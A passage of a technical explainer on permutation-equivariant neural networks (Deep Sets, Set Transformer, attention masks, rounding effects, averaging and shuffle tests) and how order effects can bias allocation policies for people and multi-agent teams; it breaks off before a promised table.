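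The theorem covers only continuous functions. The rule "give the place to the neediest person" is not continuous, because a tiny change in a score can move the whole place from one person to another. A network can approximate such a rule well only when the leading scores are not nearly tied. The theorem also assumes that the table describes individuals, but some data record relations between people, such as who lives with whom. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (2025) notes that common graph networks can tell apart only those graphs of relations that the Weisfeiler–Leman test can, and this test fails on some pairs.

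### How large the summary must be

The construction uses n power sums for n people. A smaller summary can be identical for different groups. For example, the needs (1, 2, 6) and (0, 4, 5) both have the sum 9 and the sum of squares 41, so a policy given only these two numbers cannot distinguish a group whose greatest need is 6 from one whose greatest need is 5.

Zaheer and colleagues had proved that a single number can be enough to summarize the group if the possible rows can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Row number r gets the code 4⁻ʳ, and the sum of the codes determines exactly which rows are present, as long as no row occurs twice. They conjectured that a similar result holds more generally. But two nearly identical rows can have completely different codes. In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) showed that for some functions, a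 one-number code must be discontinuous at every possible value. Neural networks compute continuous functions, so they cannot implement such a code.

Suppose each row is one number and φ and ρ are continuous. Wagstaff and colleagues found that a summed summary then needs at least M numbers to represent every continuous permutation-invariant function on groups of up to M people, and that M numbers are always enough.

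Their proof that fewer than M numbers are not enough uses the maximum. Suppose a sum of codes φ(x) determines the maximum for groups of every size up to M, and two groups of M people have the same sum. Their maxima must then be equal. Removing the person with the maximum from each group subtracts the same code from both sums, so the remaining groups also have equal sums and therefore equal maxima. Repeating this shows that the two groups contain the same values. The summary must therefore differ whenever two groups of M people have different values, and no continuous function can do this with fewer than M numbers, because the M values vary independently.

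Maximum pooling finds the maximum with one number, though Wagstaff and colleagues prove that it has a similar limit for other functions. Sums can also approximate the maximum. Zaheer and colleagues use two, the sum of e^(αx) and the sum of x·e^(αx), and the second divided by the first approaches the maximum as α grows. With α = 1, this ratio is 5.90 for needs of 1, 2 and 6, but 7.05 for the applicants with needs of 7.0, 7.2 and 6.9, which is close to their mean. Reaching 7.20 requires an α of about 20, which makes the sums more than 60 digits long.

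Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to find the median of a group. The error fell as the summary grew, then levelled off at a size that rose roughly in proportion to the size of the group. That size stayed below M because the networks learned to estimate the median for typical data instead of computing it exactly. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) nevertheless reports that a summary larger than M makes training more efficient and improves results.

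The summary must be larger when each person's row has several attributes. According to *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023), general constructions for N people with D attributes use a summary whose size grows like N to the power D. The size grows only like N × D if some continuous function gives every distinct row in a group a distinct number. The paper also cites Amir and colleagues' bound of 2N(D + 1) + 1, which is 501 numbers for 50 people with four attributes.

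A small summary is enough for a policy that compares each person with the group average. A policy that admits the top ten people needs the exact cut-off, which is as hard to summarise as a median. If the summary is too small, people near the cut-off may get the wrong decision. Testing the policy by shuffling the order of the people won't reveal these errors, because the policy is still equivariant.

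### Group sizes not seen in training

The shared weights let a network accept a group of any size, but its decisions may still be poor at sizes missing from training. Zaheer and colleagues got good results at larger sizes on a task that suited the design, because the right answer was itself a sum. They trained a network to add up at most ten digits and tested it on up to a hundred. It did much better than recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. With up to 50 images of handwritten digits, its errors were about what one would expect from misreading 1% of the images, which makes about 40% of the sums of 50 wrong.

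Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, give a general condition for a model to transfer between groups of different sizes. The modeler first decides when a small group and a large one count as the same problem. For example, the large group might contain the same number of copies of each person in the small one (duplication), or it might be the small group with rows of zeros added (zero-padding). The model transfers if it gives matching results for equivalent groups and its results change only gradually between similar ones. Some existing networks don't meet this condition, and Levin and colleagues found that this hurt their performance.

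The choice between the mean and sum rules depends on the problem, as the household example shows. If the fund has a fixed budget per household, doubling the group should not change each payment, and under the mean rule it doesn't. If the total budget is fixed, doubling the group should halve each payment, and adding a household with no need should not change the other payments, as under the sum rule. A network with the wrong equivalence would apply the wrong policy to larger groups, however accurate it was in training.

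Levin and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling*, ask when a small error on groups of up to n people guarantees a small error on groups of every size. For duplication, they compare two groups by drawing random samples of people from each, with replacement. Functions that vary smoothly with the make-up of these samples can be learned from small groups, and the necessary size does not depend on how large the later groups are. For zero-padding, they assign people at random to a fixed number of bins and add up each bin. In both cases, the possible groups must be limited so that, roughly, finitely many examples come close to all of them. A total need that keeps growing with the population violates this condition, which formally explains the problem with sums.

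Where the summary enters the network also matters. In *Graph Set Transformer*, Escrig Molina, Chen and Probst (2026) trained networks on sets of three to five random graphs, which are collections of points and links, and tested them on larger sets. The networks had to mark points exactly two links away from a point that had the most links in the whole set. A Deep Sets version, which combined the graphs only after processing each one alone, had an average precision of 0.826 on sets of 8, 0.809 on sets of 10 and 0.786 on sets of 12, where 1 is perfect. Their own network stayed between 0.969 and 0.977. It returned information about the set to every point at every layer, using self-attention, in which each member takes a weighted average over all members. Self-attention alone does not explain the difference, because another network that used it only at the end fell from 0.871 to 0.858.

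It is safest to train a policy on the group sizes it will be used on. Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues (2026) train networks on simulated graphs to estimate unknown quantities. In *From Mice to Trains*, they warn that the simulations must cover the graph sizes found in practice, or the estimates become systematically biased. Testing a population policy on groups larger than any in its training data would show how much the policy depends on group size.

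## Self-attention between people, and what breaks its symmetry

Pooling gives every row the same summary of the group, but some decisions need a different comparison for each person. A scholarship committee, for example, might compare each applicant with others from the same school. Self-attention, the main operation in Transformer neural networks, allows this by computing a separate weighted average of the group for each row.

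### Queries, keys and values

The network multiplies each row xᵢ by three matrices of learned weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The results are three lists of numbers, called the query qᵢ, the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ. The match between person i's query and person j's key determines how much person j counts for person i, and person j's value is what enters the average. Jedhoff and colleagues give the standard formulas, in which d is the length of a key:

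sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

zᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

The first line scores every pair of people. The second applies a softmax to person i's scores, so the weights add up to 1. The third computes the weighted average that row i receives.

Suppose applicants E and F come from one school and have grades of 60 and 80, while G and H come from another and have grades of 85 and 95. The network has learned queries and keys that give a score of 5 to any pair from the same school, including an applicant paired with themselves, and 0 to any other pair. The values are the grades. Each applicant's attention weights are then 0.497 for each person from their own school and 0.003 for each person from the other. The weighted average is 70.1 for E and F and 89.9 for G and H, close to the true school averages of 70 and 90. F is about 10 points above their school's average,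 and G is about 5 points below theirs. With mean pooling, all four would receive the overall mean of 80, and G would look better than F.

A pooled summary could support the same comparison if it held the total grade and the number of applicants for every school, but with 500 schools that takes 1,000 numbers. Self-attention makes comparisons between particular people easier to learn, although a network with one pooled layer can in principle already approximate any continuous equivariant function. Self-attention also includes mean pooling as a special case, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Set Transformer*, because a query of zeros gives everyone the same weight, 1/n.

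### Why reordering the rows only reorders the results

Let Q, K and V be the tables of all queries, keys and values, and let S = QKᵀ/√d be the table of scores. Self-attention is then softmax(S)V, with the softmax applied to each row of S separately. Replacing X by PX has the following effects:

1. The queries become (PX)W_Q = P(XW_Q) = PQ. In the same way, the keys become PK and the values PV.
2. The scores become (PQ)(PK)ᵀ/√d = P S Pᵀ. This is the old table of scores with its rows and columns in the new order.
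3. The weights become softmax(P S Pᵀ) = P softmax(S) Pᵀ. Each person still has the same n scores, so the denominator is the same, and each weight moves with its score.
4. The result becomes P softmax(S) Pᵀ P V = P softmax(S) V, because Pᵀ undoes P.

The output for the shuffled table is therefore the old output in the new order, which is the definition of equivariance.

A Transformer usually runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V. It joins their outputs row by row and multiplies the result on the right by another matrix, which leaves P in front. The rest of the layer processes each row separately with the same weights, so the layer is equivariant, and so is a stack of layers. A shared decision head can then turn each final row into a decision.

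### The Set Transformer

Lee and colleagues combined these parts into a network for unordered groups. Its basic block takes two tables, using the first for the queries and the second for the keys and values. It adds the resulting averages to the first table, then processes each row further. If both tables are X, every person attends to the whole group.

The number of attention weights grows with the square of the group size. For 10,000 people, each head needs 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights, which take up 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Lee and colleagues reduced this number with inducing points, a small table I of m learned rows that don't represent people. The inducing points first attend to the people and produce m summaries, and the people then attend to those summaries. With m = 32, each step needs 32 × 10,000 = 320,000 weights, for a total of 640,000, about 156 times fewer than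 full attention. Doubling the group size doubles this total, but would quadruple the number of weights in full attention.

The shortcut is still equivariant. Shuffling the people reorders the keys and values together, so the m summaries stay the same and each person attends to the same ones as before. But people no longer attend to each other directly, because all the information they get about the group passes through 32 rows. That may be enough to find a few broad types of applicant, but not to find one particular relative among 10,000 people.

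The third component is pooling by attention. A learned row called a seed supplies a query, and the weighted average it receives becomes the summary of the group. Unlike a mean, this summary can give most of its weight to a few people. The network can use several seeds to produce several summaries.

Lee and colleagues tested self-attention and pooling by attention separately and together. In one task, the network received 6 to 10 images of handwritten characters and had to count the different characters, which required comparing the images. A network that processed each image alone and then averaged the results was right 43.8% of the time. Replacing the average with pooling by attention raised accuracy to 45.7%, while keeping the average and adding self-attention between the images raised it to 56.6%. Using both raised it to 60.4%. In another task, the network had to sort 100 to 500 photographs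 into four groups, and pooling by attention helped more than self-attention. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping, the plain network scored 0.56, self-attention alone 0.58, pooling by attention alone 0.76 and both together 0.90. The version with 16 inducing points scored 0.92.

Attention doesn't improve results on every task. When Lee and colleagues trained networks to find the largest number in a list, maximum pooling had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the Set Transformer and 2.13 for mean pooling. *Matrix Zonotopic Attention* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) compared the Set Transformer with Deep Sets on newer tasks. On a task that involved matching two sets of points, the Set Transformer explained 90% of the variation in the answers and Deep Sets explained 65%. On a task of learning from a few examples, Deep Sets scored 72% and the Set Transformer 65%, although Deep Sets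 had less than a fifth as many weights.

### Labels for positions and slots

*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes attention as an average over the rows visible to a given row, weighted by similarity. This description helps show where order can get back in. A designer can add position to the contents of the rows or make the set of visible rows depend on position. Even if the designer does neither, the computed average can depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms.

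Positional encodings break the symmetry by making each row's contents depend on its position. Engineers introduced them because attention's equivariance is a defect in text, where "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. In the original design, the network adds a list of numbers tᵢ to the row in position i. If T is the table of these lists, the network receives X + T. After a shuffle it receives PX + T, which generally differs from P(X + T) because the lists stay in place while the people move. The proof above then fails at its first step, and the network can learn the first-row bonus described in the earlier example.

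Some encodings represent only the difference between two positions. Rotary encoding, for example, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting score, which depends on the contents of rows i and j and on i − j. No row has a fixed label, but two applicants can influence each other more when they are adjacent in the table than when they are far apart.

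Policies for teams often give each member a learned identity embedding, a list of numbers that lets members specialise. If the embedding belongs to a slot in the input rather than to a particular member, it works like a positional encoding. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, trained Transformers with both kinds of label to steer three simulated agents towards three landmarks. They then shuffled the agents' observations, ran the network and returned each output to the agent it belonged to, without changing anything in the simulated world. On average, 50% of the agents' preferred actions changed. The experiment had only three training runs, but the average varied little between them. In a single run with four agents, 33% of the actions changed.

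An embedding that stays with the same person when the group is reordered would preserve equivariance, like any other attribute. But a population policy would then have to store a learned adjustment for each named person, which is hard to justify.

### Causal masks

Language models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each row attend only to itself and earlier rows by setting all other attention weights to zero. The mask depends on position, so shuffling the people changes which other people's rows each person's row can attend to.

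Suppose applicants A, B and C have need scores of 7.0, 7.2 and 6.9, and attention gives equal weight to each person's own row and every row before it. In the order A, B, C, the averages are 7.0 for A, 7.1 for B and 7.03 for C. In the order C, B, A, they are 6.9 for C, 7.05 for B and 7.03 for A. The first person on the list is compared with nobody, and only the last is compared with the whole group.

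The imbalance grows with the number of layers. In the example, the first row makes up one third of what the third row receives after one layer. In the second layer, the third row averages over rows that already contain the first, so the first row's share rises to 61%. It is 79% after three layers and more than 99% after ten. Wu and colleagues proved that, as layers are added, the first row's share approaches 1 for every row, whatever the rows contain. Restricting each row to a window of recent rows slows the process but doesn't stop it.

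Their theorem concerns networks made only of attention layers. Real Transformers also carry each row's contents forward from layer to layer, which should weaken the effect. Wu and colleagues found in experiments that encodings that reduce attention to distant rows partly offset it too.

Removing the positional encodings does not make such a network symmetric. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) found that language models without them performed about as well as standard ones and that their internal states still contained information about position. The paper conjectured that the model can infer a row's position from the number of rows that row can attend to.

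Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found another possible source of position information. Neighbouring rows average over almost the same earlier rows, so their contents become similar. Zuo et al. measured how often the nearer of two earlier rows was also the more similar one. The rate was around 50% for the inputs, as expected by chance, and between 80% and 99% after a single layer. It was high even in untrained networks, so the effect comes from the mask itself. Most chatbots have causal masks, which is one reason to expect order effects when a language model compares candidates.

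A policy can also create the same dependence among its outputs by making decisions one after another. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a design for teams, chooses the first agent's action, uses it as an input when choosing the second agent's, and so on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that early agents therefore influence later ones. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) cites several studies in which decision order substantially affected performance, and proposes choosing all actions together.

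### Empty rows

Attention needs the same mask for empty rows as pooling does. Without one, each person's result depends on how much padding the table contains. This dependence does not violate equivariance as long as the empty rows are identical, because shuffling the real people still only shuffles their results.

*Accelerating Quantum Monte Carlo Calculations with Set-Equivariant Architectures and Transfer Learning* (Gallego, Roca-Jerat and colleagues, 2025) uses a padding mask so that a Set Transformer can take samples of different sizes without any row attending to the padding. Unlike a causal mask, a padding mask preserves permutation equivariance, because it depends on whether a row is real and moves with the row when the rows are reordered.

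### Rounding

The proof of equivariance assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 still gives 100. In the opposite order, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 0.8 + 100 rounds to 101. Attention adds n numbers in the softmax and n more in the weighted average, so shuffling the rows can change the last digits of the result.

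In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) constructed weights that let a Transformer recover the order of its rows from rounding errors alone, with no positional encodings or causal mask. If all the rows are different, such a network can treat any two orders differently, unless they differ only by a swap of the first two rows. That swap has no effect because their proof assumes that numbers are added from left to right, and x₁ + x₂ equals x₂ + x₁ even after rounding. The proof doesn't show that training tends to find such weights.

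Equal treatment of equals still holds in their setting. Two people with identical rows have identical queries, and the network adds up the same numbers in the same order for both, so they get the same output. Testing whether identical applicants get identical scores would therefore not reveal this fault.

Coarse rounding can also keep the network from registering some people. When a running total becomes large enough, adding another small number no longer changes it. Park and colleagues show that with an 8-bit number format that stores only two binary digits after the point, a Transformer gives each type of person the same output whether the list has 12 people of one type followed by 24 of another, or 11 followed by 25.

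In practice, the order of addition can vary even when the table stays the same. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), graphics processors add partial results in parallel, in an order that can depend on scheduling and batch size. The resulting differences are usually in the last digits and rarely matter. But when two options have almost the same score, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking and so change which word a language model produces next, or which person a policy selects for the last place.

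*Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) avoids the problem in its theoretical model by always adding numbers from smallest to largest. The total then depends only on which numbers are present. A real system would have to sort the numbers before every sum, which takes time.

### A current design: OR-Transformer

*OR-Transformer* (2026) describes a policy for restocking a warehouse with up to 1,024 kinds of goods. In each period, the policy decides whether to place an order and how much of each item to include. Placing an order has a fixed cost no matter how many items are in it, so ordering items together saves money. Storing leftover stock and failing to meet demand also cost money, and deliveries take one to four periods.

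Each item has a row of 11 numbers, including its current stock, the quantities on their way and its typical demand. One additional row holds four facts about the whole system, such as the fixed cost of an order. Three separate Transformers read this table. The first gives the probability p of placing an order and the second gives the list of quantities Q. The third estimates the future cost V, which is needed only for training. If s is the state of the warehouse and P reorders the items, then

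p(Ps) = p(s), V(Ps) = V(s) and Q(Ps) = P Q(s).

The probability and the cost estimate describe the whole warehouse, so they are invariant. The network calculates them from the additional row, which stays in place when the items are listed in a different sequence. The quantities are equivariant, and the network calculates each item's quantity from that item's final row, using the same formula for every item. The design has no positional encodings, item labels or causal mask, and its only mask hides empty rows. The averages it uses to rescale the inputs also don't depend on the sequence of the items.

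With 1,024 items, OR-Transformer's average cost over 50 decisions was 0.35 million, about 75% below the 1.39 million of the best competing learned policy. This figure comes from a single training run, because training at that size took a lot of compute. With 64 items, the researchers trained every method 30 times, and the average costs were 20,000 for OR-Transformer and 115,000 for the best competing learned policy.

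This advantage required both OR-Transformer's symmetric design and its training method, which calculated how a small change in each quantity would affect later costs in the simulation. With 64 items, a competitor that used the same Transformer design but learned its quantities by trial and error had a cost of 124,000, while an ordinary network without the symmetry, trained with OR-Transformer's method, had a cost of 115,000. For one or four items, that ordinary network had slightly lower costs than OR-Transformer.

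The researchers also compared the policy with Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best plan before each decision. With 1,024 items and a limit of ten minutes per decision, OR-Transformer's cost was 96% lower, but only because Gurobi ran out of time at every decision and ordered nothing. In a fairer test with six hours per decision, OR-Transformer's cost over eight decisions was 19.1% lower, and it needed 0.04 seconds in total, compared with almost 49 hours for Gurobi. These times exclude training, which took about 164 million simulated steps.

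The rows in this system are goods, which have no claim to fair treatment. The designers left out the order of the items because it contains no information about what to buy. The decisions are also easier in one respect than many decisions about people, because each item has its own maximum quantity but the total has no limit. Ordering more of one item therefore never forces the policy to order less of another.

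## Building the symmetry in, or training and testing for it

An equivariant network does not have to learn from data that two orders of the same list describe the same group. Suppose each of n people is in one of s possible states. An ordered table can then take sⁿ forms, so ten people with low, medium or high need give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible tables. If order doesn't matter, all that remains of a table is how many people are in each state. The number of possible counts is

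C(n + s − 1, s − 1),

the number of ways to choose s − 1 things from n + s − 1. For ten people and three states it is C(12, 2) = 66. To see why, draw the people as ten dots in a row and insert two bars, one between low and medium need and one between medium and high. The drawing has twelve places, and choosing two of them for the bars fixes all three counts.

Doubling the group to 20 people raises the number of ordered tables to almost 3.5 billion, but raises the number of counts to only 231. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* similarly states that, with symmetry, the space training must search grows only polynomially with the number of agents in a team.

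The policy also needs a decision for every person. Listing these decisions for every ordered table would take 590,490 entries, ten per table. A deterministic equivariant policy gives everyone in the same state the same decision, so for each count it needs only one entry per state that occurs. Low need occurs in 55 of the 66 counts, because once one person has low need, the other nine can form C(11, 2) = 55 different counts. The same is true of medium and high need, so the total is 165 entries.

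The number of tables can shrink by a factor of at most n!, and the factor comes close to n! only when most groups contain few people in the same state. In the example it is about 900, far less than 10! = 3,628,800, because swapping two people with the same need doesn't produce a new table. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Multiagent State Space* (Hao, Mao and colleagues, 2022), which appeared a year later as *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks*, gives figures for five agents with 30 possible states each. In that case, 24.3 million tables shrink to 278,256 counts, a factor of 87, compared with 5! = 120.

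These factors do not translate directly into data savings, because even an ordinary network generalises between similar tables. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, notes that theory predicts a saving equal to the number of symmetries, but that researchers cite this prediction more often than they measure it. Adly's small study used rotated points instead of reordered lists. Its estimate was close to the prediction, but the more cautious of its two uncertainty ranges included the possibility of no effect.

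### Evidence from learned policies

Cai and colleagues studied how symmetry lets a policy reuse data. An equivariant policy does not know which recipient is which, so it can learn from many different groups of recipients at once. They derive an error bound of the form

c₁ + c₂/√(NT) + c₃ε,

where N is the number of examples per group, T is the number of groups and ε measures how much the groups' problems differ. From 50 recipients one can form more than 10 billion groups of ten. But these groups overlap heavily, so their examples are far from independent and the real gain must be much smaller than that number suggests.

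In a simulation, Cai and colleagues trained one policy on up to 2,000 real examples of dividing a resource among ten recipients. They trained another on only 20 real examples plus shuffled copies of them. The copies improved the second policy, but it performed much worse than the first when the reward formula differed between recipients, because shuffling assumes that the recipients are interchangeable.

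They also trained policies to divide money among ten financial instruments, using prices from 2009 to 2018, and tested them on prices from 2019. A policy trained on many such portfolios learned faster and earned more than policies trained on one portfolio each. Training on 30 portfolios worked better than training on five, and the policies also did well on instruments outside the training data. The researchers compared these policies with ones trained on a single portfolio and with an equal split of the money, but not with an order-sensitive network. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of training on many portfolios, which symmetry makes possible, rather than the benefit of symmetry alone.

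Hao and colleagues made that comparison, though the rows in their main experiments describe what a single agent sees. Each agent controls one unit in battles from the game StarCraft II and receives a list of allies and enemies. Its score for moving north should be invariant to the order of the enemies. Its attack scores should be equivariant, so that each enemy's score follows it to its new row. Their network generates separate weights for each row from the row's contents. With five training runs in each of eight difficult scenarios, it reached a 100% win rate in almost all of them and usually beat the same training method with an ordinary network. Making the ordinary network larger did not help. In one scenario, it had about 110,000 weights to the symmetric network's 73,000 and did worse.

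A simple Deep Sets version did worse than the ordinary network. It added up the rows before scoring the actions, so its attack scores were invariant when they should have been equivariant, and it could not match a score to an enemy. With an equivariant output layer, the Deep Sets version did better than the ordinary network but still worse than the full design. Hao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the Deep Sets version's use of the same weights for every row.

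Xu and colleagues tested their equivariant policy on whole teams. In existing training methods where each agent acts on its own observations, they replaced the separate policies with one network that receives every agent's observations. The table shows results for two of these methods, QMIX and QPLEX, using the best policies from five training runs. In the warehouse, robots earn one point for each shelf they deliver.

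| Task | Method | Separate policies | Equivariant team policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, tiny map, 4 robots | QMIX | 21.52 | 27.41 |
| Warehouse, tiny map, 4 robots | QPLEX | 23.20 | 44.57 |
| Warehouse, small map, 4 robots | QPLEX | 3.84 | 16.45 |
| StarCraft, 6 units against 8 | QPLEX | 0% wins | 57.5% wins |
| StarCraft, narrow corridor | QPLEX | 82.5% wins | 96.3% wins |
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30 | QPLEX | 99.4% wins | 97.5% wins |

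Unlike the old policies, the new one also saw the whole team, so these gains combine the effect of symmetry with the effect of the extra information. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of symmetry in a smaller experiment by giving an ordinary network and an equivariant one the same observations. Teams of four, five or eight agents had to spread out over the same number of landmarks. The equivariant network earned more reward at every team size. For eight agents, it had about 13,200 weights, compared with 23,700 for the ordinary network.

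The inputs in these experiments included an ID for each agent. Like the clerk's numbers for the applicants, these IDs let even an equivariant network treat agent 1 differently from the others.

### Shuffled training data and penalties

A designer who wants to keep an order-sensitive network can try to teach it the symmetry. The simplest way is data augmentation, which here means shuffling the rows of a table together with their correct decisions and adding the result to the training data. If people near the top of the original lists often got places, the shuffled copies remove that pattern, because each person now appears in every row about equally often. But augmentation doesn't guarantee that the trained network will treat two orders exactly alike.

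Augmentation can also make training harder. When Hao and colleagues shuffled the inputs of the ordinary StarCraft network, its results improved in one of the four scenarios they tried and collapsed in the other three. They also trained small networks to multiply two whole numbers from 1 to 30, a task in which order makes no difference. The network trained on shuffled data had a mean squared error of 1,496. Among the networks with built-in symmetry, Deep Sets did little better at 1,401, while self-attention reached 49 and Hao and colleagues' own design reached 6. Built-in symmetry therefore helps only if the network can also represent the task well.

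Research on geometric symmetries, such as rotations, is more favourable to augmentation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained equivariant and ordinary Transformers to predict how solid objects interact. The equivariant networks needed less data, but the ordinary ones caught up when they trained on augmented data for long enough. The equivariant networks were still better for any given amount of computation. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports that built-in symmetry made a network for predicting properties of molecules improve faster as data grew, but augmentation sometimes gave smaller errors when data were scarce. Neither experiment involved reordering a list of people, where the number of symmetries grows as n! with the number of people, n.

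A second approach is to penalise order dependence directly. At each training step, the program picks a random permutation P and adds

λ‖Pᵀf(PX) − f(X)‖²

to the quantity that training minimises. Here Pᵀ puts the outputs back in their original order, the double bars measure the size of the difference, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018) suggest a similar penalty in *Janossy Pooling*, on the difference between the outputs for two random orders. Fair-ER, a method for sharing rewards more evenly within a team, also uses a penalty. According to *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025), combining a penalty with augmentation can turn the set of equivariant networks into an attractor, so that training pulls nearby networks towards it. A real training run stops after a finite number of steps, however, and may leave some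 order effects behind.

### Averaging over orders

Averaging removes the order effects exactly, without any change to the network. The program runs the network on every order of the rows, puts each set of outputs back in the original order and takes the mean. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, give a general formula, which for a list of n people becomes

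f̄(X) = (1/n!) × the sum of Pᵀf(PX) over all permutations P.

Reordering the list by Q changes the terms to Pᵀf(PQX). If R = PQ, then R runs through all permutations as P does, and Pᵀ = QRᵀ. The sum is therefore Q times the original sum, so f̄(QX) = Q f̄(X).

In the earlier example, applicants A, B and C have need scores of 7.0, 7.2 and 6.9, and the network adds 0.5 to the score of whoever is in the first row. Each applicant is first in two of the six orders, so averaging the scores over all six adds 0.17 to everyone. The scores become 7.17, 7.37 and 7.07, and B gets the place. The program must average the scores before it chooses. If it averages the final decisions instead, each applicant wins in two of the six orders and ends up with a one-third chance, which is also equivariant but ignores need.

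A program can also make any policy equivariant in distribution by shuffling the list once at random, running the network and returning the decisions to their owners, because nobody's original row affects where the shuffle puts them. With the bonus of 0.5, however, the place always goes to whoever lands in the first row.

Averaging over all orders would take 3,628,800 runs for ten people, so in practice a program averages over a random sample. With 20 random orders in the example, B gets the place about 98% of the time. Murphy and colleagues trained a recurrent network to calculate the variance of ten numbers. Its typical error was 1.43 with one random order and 1.20 with the average over 20. In a protein classification task, accuracy rose when they averaged over three orders instead of one, but hardly improved further with seven.

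Murphy and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the network processes only a few people at a time. Ten people form 90 ordered pairs, so averaging over all pairs takes little compute and is still exact. Deep Sets is the case in which the network processes one person at a time. In a test of counting the different digits in a list, a network with a very simple final step was 36% accurate with single digits, 74% with pairs and 89% with triples. With a more powerful final network, all three versions were always right.

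Averaging a network's outputs at test time can make up for what augmentation misses in training. In Adly's study, a network trained on rotated copies of each point never reached the target accuracy of 80% in cases where the equivariant network did. When Adly also averaged its outputs over all rotations, it matched the equivariant network exactly, because the equivariant network was itself an average over rotations and the two had become the same calculation. Averaging over the wrong rotations was worse than imposing no symmetry. *Positional Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Learning Permutation Non-equivariant Wireless Policies* found with antennas that the best policy is not always equivariant, so a designer should check that order is irrelevant before imposing equivariance.

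### Sorting the rows first

Sorting takes much less computation than averaging. The program sorts the rows into a standard order based on their contents, runs the network once and returns each decision to the person it concerns. The network receives the same input however the list was shuffled, so the policy is equivariant as long as no rows tie in the sort.

The choice of sorting column can change who is selected. Suppose the program sorts applicants by surname, and the surnames of A, B and C begin with those letters. The network still adds 0.5 for the first row, so A always scores 7.5 and gets the place ahead of B, who scores 7.2. The policy is equivariant and passes every shuffle test, but A has won because of a surname. If A takes a name beginning with Z, B moves to the first row and gets the place. An auditor can find this fault only by changing surnames while keeping everything else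 fixed.

Sorting by a poorly chosen column also makes the network less accurate. Murphy and colleagues cite a study of networks of linked items in which sorting by a measure of importance gave worse results than a random order. If two applicants tie because they share a surname, and the software leaves them in their original order, their place in the list can affect the result again.

Sorting by even a relevant column can make the network's output jump. Suppose each row holds a person's need score and age, and the program sorts the rows by need, greatest first. B has a need of 7.20 and is 30, while A has a need of 7.19 and is 60, so the network receives the ages in the order 30, 60. If A's need rises to 7.21, the order becomes 60, 30, and the output may change abruptly. If need were the only column, the sorted list would barely change, from (7.20, 7.19) to (7.21, 7.20).

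Dym and colleagues prove that no method of choosing a single order avoids such jumps when rows contain two or more numbers. A plain average over orders avoids them only if it includes all n! orders. A weighted average can avoid them with far fewer, if each order's weight shrinks to zero as the data approach a point where that order would drop out. For a function with one output for the whole group, a weighted average over ten people with four attributes each needs at most 36 orders, as long as no two rows are identical.

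### Measuring order effects

A shuffle test runs the policy on a table and on a shuffled copy, puts the second set of outputs back in the original order and compares the two. Thakur and Singhal use three measures:

1. The output error is ‖Pᵀf(PX) − f(X)‖², the sum of the squared differences between the scores.
2. The divergence compares the probabilities of each decision. If a person's probability of decision a is π(a) before the shuffle and π′(a) after it, the divergence is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/π′(a)) over all decisions. It is zero only if the probabilities are the same.
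3. The share of changed decisions is the fraction of people whose most likely decision is different.

With the bonus of 0.5, changing the applicants' order from A, B, C to B, A, C lowers A's score from 7.5 to 7.0 and raises B's from 7.2 to 7.7. The output error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and two of the three decisions change. With a bonus of 0.1, the output error is 0.02 and no decision changes, because B gets the place in both orders. The output error is nonzero even for the smaller bonus, which changes no decision in the test, while the share of changed decisions measures how much the order matters to the people in the table. For a policy that uses chance, the divergence is more informative than a comparison of single draws, which can differ even when the probabilities are equal. If shuffling lowers someone's chance of a place from 50% to 40%, the divergence for that person is 0.02.

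A policy that receives identity labels needs a further test. *MAWAM* (2026), which describes a model for robots that handle objects together, distinguishes two operations. The first moves all of a robot's data, including its identity code, to another position in the input, and the robot's actions should move with it. The second changes only the identity codes. An ordinary shuffle test covers only the first operation, so it would not detect that a policy gives a bonus to whichever applicant is number 1. Renumbering the applicants would reveal the bonus. The MAWAM model is only approximately equivariant under the first operation, because its camera-view label stays with the input position.

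### When a penalty makes everyone act alike

A policy can also pass a shuffle test by giving everyone the same output, for example by rejecting every applicant. Reordering identical outputs changes nothing, so all three measures are zero.

Thakur and Singhal found that penalties can push training in this direction. They trained their order-sensitive Transformers on the landmark task, where the agents usually need to spread out, using the penalty from above at different strengths. They then recorded how often all agents preferred the same action. The table gives averages over three training runs.

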